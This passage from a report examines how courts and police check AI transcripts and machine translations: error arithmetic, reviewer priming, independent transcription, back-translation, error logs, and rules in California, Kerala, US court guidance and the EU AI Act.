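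One bad interpreter can affect hundreds of cases, but a fault in a popular app can affect many thousands. Running the same program twice is also a poor check, because the second run will probably repeat the first one's mistakes. By contrast, if two people each mishear a word 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will mishear it only 1% of the time. In practice people's mistakes are not fully independent, because a mumbled word is hard for everyone, so the real figure would be higher.

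Because an app repeats its errors, once somebody discovers that it mistranslates a particular request, lawyers know what to look for in other cases and the supplier can correct the error for every user at once. Finding an interpreter's errors means checking her cases one by one. But if the supplier fixes the app without telling anyone, people whose cases involved the old version may never learn that they had grounds for a challenge.

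### When a machine draft is the better option

Machine drafts best suit people who would otherwise have no transcript and who can check the parts that matter. Suppose the prosecution gives a defence lawyer 200 hours of police footage. A detective told the Lords committee that a typist can need up to a day for each half hour of interview. At that rate, a full transcript of the footage could take up to 400 working days. A searchable machine draft might lead the lawyer to a useful passage within minutes, and she could then play that part of the footage. As with the Irish search tool, a failed search does not prove that nobody said the words.

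A victim who cannot afford an official transcript could use a draft to choose which few pages to pay for, but should not rely on it to decide that nothing went wrong at the trial.

Translation software is most useful for everyday conversations in which both people can correct a misunderstanding. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice tested AI interpreting in eight prisons, in around 100 languages and only for non-legal discussions. The system also produced line-by-line transcripts, which a whispering interpreter does not. The ministry said it could not yet publish a plan for AI interpreting in courts because the technology first had to be proven reliable and accepted by judges and court users.

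Who bears the risk also matters. A lawyer who searches footage with software accepts the chance of missing something in order to help her client. When police use the same software to transcribe a suspect's interview, they save time, but the suspect bears most of the risk of a wrong word. The Malayalam speaker in California might reasonably have accepted an app to tell him the date of his next hearing, but for his testimony, a two-week wait for an interpreter added little to the six years.

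## Verification procedures and how well they work

Most rules for these tools rely on a person checking the software's draft before anyone uses it. The check helps, but errors can still get past it.

### What a check leaves behind

Suppose software transcribes a 6,000-word police interview, about 40 minutes of talk, with a word error rate of 5%. The number of meaning-changing errors left after a check is:

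errors left = words × word error rate × share that change the meaning × share the reviewer misses

The draft contains 300 errors. If a third of them change the meaning, a reviewer who corrects 70% of those 100 errors misses 30.

The assumed share of a third is probably too high, because in the tests by Harrington and colleagues closer to a fifth of all errors were plausible substitutions that changed the meaning. With a fifth, 18 errors would remain. But the assumed 70% may be optimistic. Only 40% of people in Harrington's York experiment corrected "Yeah I know", although that was a single, difficult error. A reviewer who caught 40% of the 100 errors would leave 60.

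A second reviewer who also catches 70% of errors would reduce the 30 that the first reviewer missed to 9 only if she were as likely to catch those as any others. But some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each reviewer catches 45%. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but together they miss about 15 errors.

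Priming makes the second check weaker still, because both reviewers read the same wrong words before they listen.

| Share of the remaining 30 errors that the second reviewer catches | Errors left |
|---|---|
| 70% | 9 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 20% | 24 |
| None | 30 |

A police force could therefore gain more from a better draft, or from a second person who works differently, than from another reviewer who repeats the first check.

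### Deciding where to use the software

Courts don't have to catch software errors in tasks they never give to software. In *Machine Translation*, written for the National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, Spulak (2025) recommends that courts never use machine translation in the courtroom or to explain legal rights and procedures. Under these limits, staff may use it to tell someone where the bathroom is, but should be careful when someone asks where to file court papers, because a wrong answer could harm the person's case.

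A simple conversation can become complicated, for example when a woman who asks for the self-help centre goes on to explain that she has missed a hearing about a restraining order. Spulak wants courts to set out in writing when a conversation has become too complex for the software, and to train staff to recognise that point. The SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes guidance on AI in interpreting, recommends that people be able to switch to a human interpreter at any time.

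No published study seems to have tested whether court staff notice in time when an exchange moves beyond routine matters. The traffic stop in *Cruz-Zamora* is a discouraging example, since the trooper began with routine questions and then used the same app to ask for permission to search the car.

Harrington recommends clearly defining which police recordings need an expert and using a standard method to sort them early in a case. At present, an officer may write down what she thinks she heard on a bad recording, and if nobody contests it, her version becomes evidence.

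### Testing on local speakers

A supplier's average accuracy can be much higher than the accuracy for some of the people a court serves. Spulak cites a 2021 study of Google's translations of hospital discharge instructions, in which accuracy was 94% for Spanish, 82% for Chinese, 68% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Newer software would probably do better, but a court in an Armenian neighbourhood would still need its own test. Speech recognition has the same problem within a language. In May 2025, a Microsoft help page listed speech recognition for only two forms of Spanish, those of Spain and Mexico.

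The University of York warns that systems can make more serious errors on non-standard accents, so a local test should count meaning-changing errors separately. It also has to be large enough to detect them when they are rare. If a police force tests 300 sentences and finds no such errors, the true rate could still be 1% of sentences, because a system with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a 6,000-word interview averaging ten words a sentence would contain about six meaning-changing errors.

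Orange County's court tested the software on educational material, mostly short documents, but deliberately included a 300-page handbook. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory, the software had trouble keeping structure and wording consistent over that length, a problem that the short documents could not have revealed.

The trial also shows why a court should not rely on automatic scores. The court used BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation's wording matches an expert's. Spanish scored only slightly higher than Vietnamese, 66.2 to 63.7, but the certified reviewers had passed far more of the Spanish sections without changes.

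In a policy brief published on 9 March 2026, researchers at the University of York proposed that police forces use such tests to reach a decision by making a safety case, a method that comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For example, a force might claim that officers can safely use a certain system to draft transcripts of clear interviews in English. It would need evidence about the system's errors on local accents and about how many of those errors its officers correct.

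The second kind of evidence is more useful to ask for, because police forces tend to assume that the check works. But a force that writes its own safety case has an interest in concluding that it does, so someone independent should review the safety case.

### Keeping the recording and the first draft

A recording lets people find and prove an error later, though it cannot prevent one. The Michigan judge could correct the AI transcript of Smith's interview because the recording existed, while the court in *Cruz-Zamora* had no record of what the trooper typed. Spulak recommends that translation apps save both the input and the output, because a court cannot judge a complaint about a live translation without a copy of what the software produced.

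If a signed police report attributes a confession to the wrong person, the AI-generated first draft can show whether the software or the officer made the mistake. The EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that the software is designed to obscure which parts of a report the AI wrote.

California now requires police to keep the draft. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and groups representing police chiefs and officers opposed it, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). It became law on October 10, 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025) records. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, a police agency must:

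1. name the AI program in the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it;
2. have the officer sign to confirm that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
3. keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report;
4. keep a record of who used the software and which footage it used.

The law applies only to software that drafts the narrative of a police report, so it probably does not cover an AI transcript of a suspect's interview or a translation of a driver's answers. Software that drafts a report from camera audio makes a transcript first, but the law defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative that AI produces, so an agency might keep the narrative and delete the transcript. The agency must also record which footage the software used, but this section of the law does not specify how long to keep the footage.

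The software's draft does not count as the officer's statement. This is fair to an officer who corrects a bad draft, since the defence should not be able to treat the software's errors as her earlier testimony. The defence can still compare the draft with her final version to judge how carefully she reviewed it.

### Labels and disclosure to the defence

Labels are meant to keep readers from treating machine output as a reliable record of what someone said. Fairfax's court tells parties that nobody has checked its machine transcripts. California's courts have a sample warning for websites that use Google Translate, stating that the translation may be wrong and suggesting that readers ask the court, a self-help centre or a lawyer. Spulak adds that a professional should translate the warning, since a machine might mistranslate it.

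There is little evidence that labels help readers find errors. In the grading experiment described earlier, experts sometimes corrected an overly harsh score less fully when they knew that AI had given it. Spulak reports that the US Department of Justice strongly discourages unreviewed machine translation, even with a disclaimer.

Labelling machine output is more useful when the reader can act on the label. A defence lawyer who knows that software produced a transcript can ask for the recording and look for the kinds of mistakes such systems make. For live conversations, Spulak recommends asking for informed consent, which gives the person a chance to request an interpreter before any errors occur.

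The defence should receive more information than the label provides. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in law enforcement, responded to a call for evidence on software in criminal trials by proposing that the manufacturer, the police or the prosecution be required to disclose error reports, update records, logs, and information about any remote access or human intervention. It also proposed pre-trial hearings at which a judge could examine the system's reliability.

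To check a transcript, the defence would also want the recording, the first draft and the exact version of the software. These would help a lawyer who suspects a problem, but hundreds of pages of logs could overwhelm one who does not know where to look. The recording and a transcript with time markers would probably help more lawyers than the logs, because anyone who speaks the language can compare the two. Harrington recommends software that links the words to the audio, so that a juror can easily find and play a passage.

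### A listener who has not seen the draft

The most direct way to avoid priming is to have someone transcribe a passage without reading the draft. Harrington recommends that independent people check transcripts at several stages, and that these people have no information about the case and no suggested wording. A police force could do it like this:

1. An officer or lawyer selects the disputed passages, and a computer adds a few at random.
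2. A second transcriber writes down what she hears and leaves a gap wherever she cannot make out the words.
3. Software compares her version with the corrected draft and lists the differences.
4. The two sides try to settle each difference, with an expert if necessary, before a jury sees either version.

If the draft omits a "not" and a second transcriber, working without seeing the draft, writes it down, comparing the two transcripts reveals the omission even if nobody suspected an error. The comparison also protects against text that the software added during silence, because a transcriber who hears only breathing is unlikely to write the same sentence. In Fraser's experiment, only one of 76 listeners wrote "Adelaide bank account" before seeing the phrase.

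No published trial appears to have measured how many AI errors this procedure catches in real cases. Many of the differences between the two transcripts would be the second transcriber's own errors, since ordinary people got 84% of the words right in Harrington's easiest test with background noise. On indistinct audio, the two transcripts might have little in common, and it might then be best to leave the passage untranscribed.

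The random passages matter because people can dispute only the errors they notice. Suppose that 30 meaning-changing errors remain in the 6,000-word interview, scattered at random, and that the second transcriber covers a tenth of it. The chance that her passages contain at least one of the errors is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If she finds an error, the force has good reason to recheck the whole interview. If only one error remains, her chance of finding it falls to 10%. Sampling therefore works well for identifying bad transcripts but will usually miss the last error in a good one.

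### A translator who works from the original

A person who knows only one of the languages cannot properly check a translation. NCSC staff saw this when a court tested software that kept translating "court" as various kinds of sports court. Spulak reports that the translation confused visitors, but court staff did not understand why because they could not read it.

Reviewers need to know the language well. In the museum experiment, only people with a strong knowledge of Spanish noticed errors that changed the meaning. Spulak therefore recommends a professional legal translator for court forms, legal instructions and transcripts, even when software produces the first version. Bilingual staff can help with everyday questions, but courts should test their language skills.

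The translator also needs the original message on the phone or the original recording of speech. The software's transcript alone is not enough, because it may already have lost part of what was said, as it did with "forced transfers" in the Egyptian speech.

In Orange County, certified translators review the court software's translations, and the court adds disclaimers explaining how it produced the text. The translators score each output and sign confidentiality agreements, according to *AI in court translation* (Runyon, 2025). *Navigating AI in court translation*, from the National Center for State Courts, reports that staff also track errors to improve the software. In the trial, the reviewers caught some serious mistakes, but the results don't show how many they missed because the court published no second, independent review.

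### Back-translation and quality flags

When no qualified translator is available, software can offer two simpler aids. Back-translation turns the translated text back into the sender's own language, and quality estimation predicts whether the translation is good, either with an overall rating or by marking doubtful words.

In a 2023 study, Nikita Mehandru and colleagues compared quality estimates and back-translation as ways to check machine translations. Physicians used them to decide whether to give patients machine-translated emergency department instructions. Quality estimates helped the physicians rely on good translations and reject bad ones, but often missed clinically dangerous errors. Back-translation helped them detect more of those errors.

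In 2025 Dayeon Ki, Kevin Duh and Marine Carpuat asked people who could not read the target language to decide whether to share a translation, first without help and then with one of four aids. Back-translation and written explanations from a language model improved their decisions. Highlighting suspected errors did not improve them significantly. The best results came from tables of questions and answers, which let readers compare answers based on the original with answers based on the translation.

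If an officer typed "Can I search the car?", such a table might include the question "What does the officer want to do?" The answer based on the original would be "search the car", while the answer based on the faulty Spanish translation might be "find the car". The officer only has to compare two short phrases, which may explain why participants also found this method the least demanding.

Neither experiment used court texts or police conversations. The participants could also read the original, like an officer who writes a question in English. Back-translation would not help a detective who cannot read a message in Tigrinya, because it would turn the English version back into Tigrinya. The sender could check the back-translation, but may be the suspect.

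Back-translation can also raise false alarms and miss errors. It exposed the bad question in Kansas, but in Alabama it raised a false alarm over "registrar". If software translates a charge of battery as "batería", the Spanish word for an electrical battery, the back-translation is "battery", which hides the error. An odd result is a good reason to stop and rephrase or call an interpreter, but a matching result does not prove that the translation is right.

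Reviewers can start with the passages that transcription software highlights, but if they check only those, they will miss any errors the software did not flag.

### Logging corrections

A record of corrections shows which errors recur and whether people are finding them. Kerala's High Court requires something close to this in the state's district courts, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Each court must record every use of AI, including which tool it used and how a person verified the output. Staff must report errors promptly to the Principal District Court, and the judge there must pass them to the High Court's IT department for a safety review.

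An error log is better than a signature alone, because the record should show whether a person listened to the recording or only read the text. The log also lets the IT department warn every court about a mistake that one court found. But it contains only the errors that people noticed, so a low number could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking.

A police force can test how well its reviewers correct transcripts. It could take an interview with a reliable transcript, put 20 realistic errors into a copy and count how many a reviewer corrects in normal working conditions. If she corrects 14, or 70%, the force can use that rate to estimate how many errors she misses in real transcripts. The test would need to include missing negatives and plausible words that sound like the right ones, because an error such as "melody" for "my lady" is easy to spot. The force would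 also need to keep the test copy out of the case file.

### What checking costs

Playing the 6,000-word interview once takes about 40 minutes. If pausing, replaying and typing corrections double or triple that time, a careful check takes 80 minutes to two hours. This is still much faster than typing the interview from scratch, which, by the detective's estimate to the House of Lords committee, could take a typist more than a day.

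Experts need far longer with indistinct audio. At the rates described earlier, an independent transcript of a disputed 30-second passage would take 30 to 50 minutes, which would be feasible in most serious cases. Forty minutes of such audio would take 40 to 67 hours, so police forces have to choose which passages to have independently transcribed.

Software's time savings are also less certain than suppliers suggest. Officers in Axon's evaluation thought its software saved them time, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the only randomised trial had found no measurable difference. The committee suggested that careful review may use up the time saved. Such review is sometimes necessary. For example, the committee had heard about a medical system that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine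 needles in the yard.

AI drafts seem more likely to save work when someone would otherwise type every word. Court News Ohio describes a court reporter who struggled with waves of transcript requests and now works from a draft that an AI program produces from the court's audio. Her judge, Andrew Ballard, said that "nothing is certified straight from AI".

Translating documents creates a similar burden. Orange County's juvenile reports usually exceed 100 pages, and the Cyberjustice Laboratory says an interpreter can translate one in three to four hours. That is at least 25 pages an hour, which seems too fast for a careful written translation, so the figure may underestimate both how long human translation takes and how much time software saves.

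In Kerala, courts had used an AI tool to put more than 317 High Court judgments and 5,136 district court judgments online in Malayalam, according to The News Minute's *Kerala HC, District Courts use AI tool to translate judgements to Malayalam*. If a proper check took one hour per judgment, one full-time translator would need about three years to check them all. Unless a court that requires verification also pays for those hours, judges and staff will be tempted to approve translations without reading them closely.

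### How the rules compare

Kerala's policy is binding, and violations can lead to disciplinary action, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, an entry in a database of public-sector AI. Courts may use only tools that the High Court or Supreme Court has approved, and qualified translators or judges must verify AI translations of legal texts and case law. A judge who reads both English and Malayalam can check the translation of a judgment well, especially if she wrote the judgment.

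The translation rule does not clearly cover testimony. Bar and Bench reported that a separate High Court memorandum requires the court to have witness depositions "recorded, endorsed and signed" before uploading them. A signature soon after the testimony is useful because the witness and judge still remember what was said. But a witness who cannot read well, or who speaks a different language from the one on the page, may sign without noticing an error.

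| Rules | Do they bind anyone? | Who checks the output | What they require or advise people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC guidance on translation | No | A professional legal translator | The input and the output |
| Orange County's workflow | It is the court's own procedure | Certified translators | A record of errors |
| Kerala's AI policy | Yes, in district courts | Translators or judges, for legal translations | The tool used and how someone checked it |
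| California's law on police reports | Yes, for police agencies | The officer who signs | The first draft and details of the footage |

None of these rules sets a maximum number of meaning-changing errors or requires testing how many errors reviewers miss. California's law leaves the check to the reporting officer, while the NCSC and Orange County use qualified outsiders.

The NCSC's translation guidance had little practical experience to draw on. Of the 11 states that replied to a survey of state language access managers, only one said its courts used such technology, and that was for English captions. The NCSC has since studied transcription too. Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) reports that the technology looks promising for making transcripts more available and courts more accessible, but also has risks.

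A bill in Congress would create a task force to collect more evidence on speech-to-text software before any rules are set. The US House of Representatives' *Oversight of AI in Courts Act* (2026) would require the Attorney General, acting through the National Institute of Justice, to set it up within 60 days of the bill becoming law, although FedScoop reported that the judiciary would do so. Under US Congress' *119 S 4154*, the task force would have to report whether the software changes the words of people with an accent, a dialect or a speech impediment. It would also study costs and cybersecurity. These are useful questions, but the bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to FedScoop, and courts are already buying the software.

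### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, which it describes as the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias and decide not to use the system.

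Awareness of automation bias may help a little, as it did in Skitka's simulator when the instructions were wrong. But Article 14 does not mention priming, and an officer who knows about automation bias can still mishear a recording because they have read the draft transcript. Suppliers could help more by linking each line of the transcript to the recording and letting officers transcribe a passage before they see the draft.

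These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and ordinary transcription mostly falls outside that group. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the Act's list of high-risk uses as complete. For courts, the list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The EU AI Act's *Recital 61* (2024) excludes purely administrative tasks that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases.

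The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives speech-to-text for court hearings as an example of a system that is not high-risk, even if it separates the speakers and its transcript goes into the case file. The Commission accepts that inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights, but reasons that the system's purpose is still technical transcription, not interpretation of the facts. Searching the transcript for a topic does not change the classification, but using AI to summarise the transcript or select the key arguments for the judge could.

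This follows the wording of the Act but doesn't match the risk well. A transcript can drop the word "not" from a witness's answer, just as a summary can omit the witness's explanation, and the judge is more likely to recognise the summary as someone's interpretation.

Under the European Commission's draft, courts and suppliers cannot avoid the rules just by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. If a supplier combines transcription, summary and recommendations so that their joint output influences a decision, the combination counts as one system. A tool like the one in Britain's asylum tribunal, which turns testimony into structured notes and summaries, might therefore be high-risk in an EU court, while a plain transcription tool would not be.

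For police, the high-risk list includes AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence or profiles people during an investigation, but not transcription or translation on their own. A tool that only transcribed a suspect's interview would probably not be covered, but one that also rated the reliability of the answers probably would be. Systems that sort emergency calls by urgency can also be high-risk, so a police force that added this function to its call transcription system could bring that system under Article 14.

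The duties for these listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in certain regulated products to August 2, 2028. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft for consultation, so their examples may change. If the speech-to-text example stays, a court that buys plain transcription software in 2028 will not have to meet Article 14, and a defendant who finds a "not" missing from the transcript will still have to rely on her fair-trial rights and the recording.
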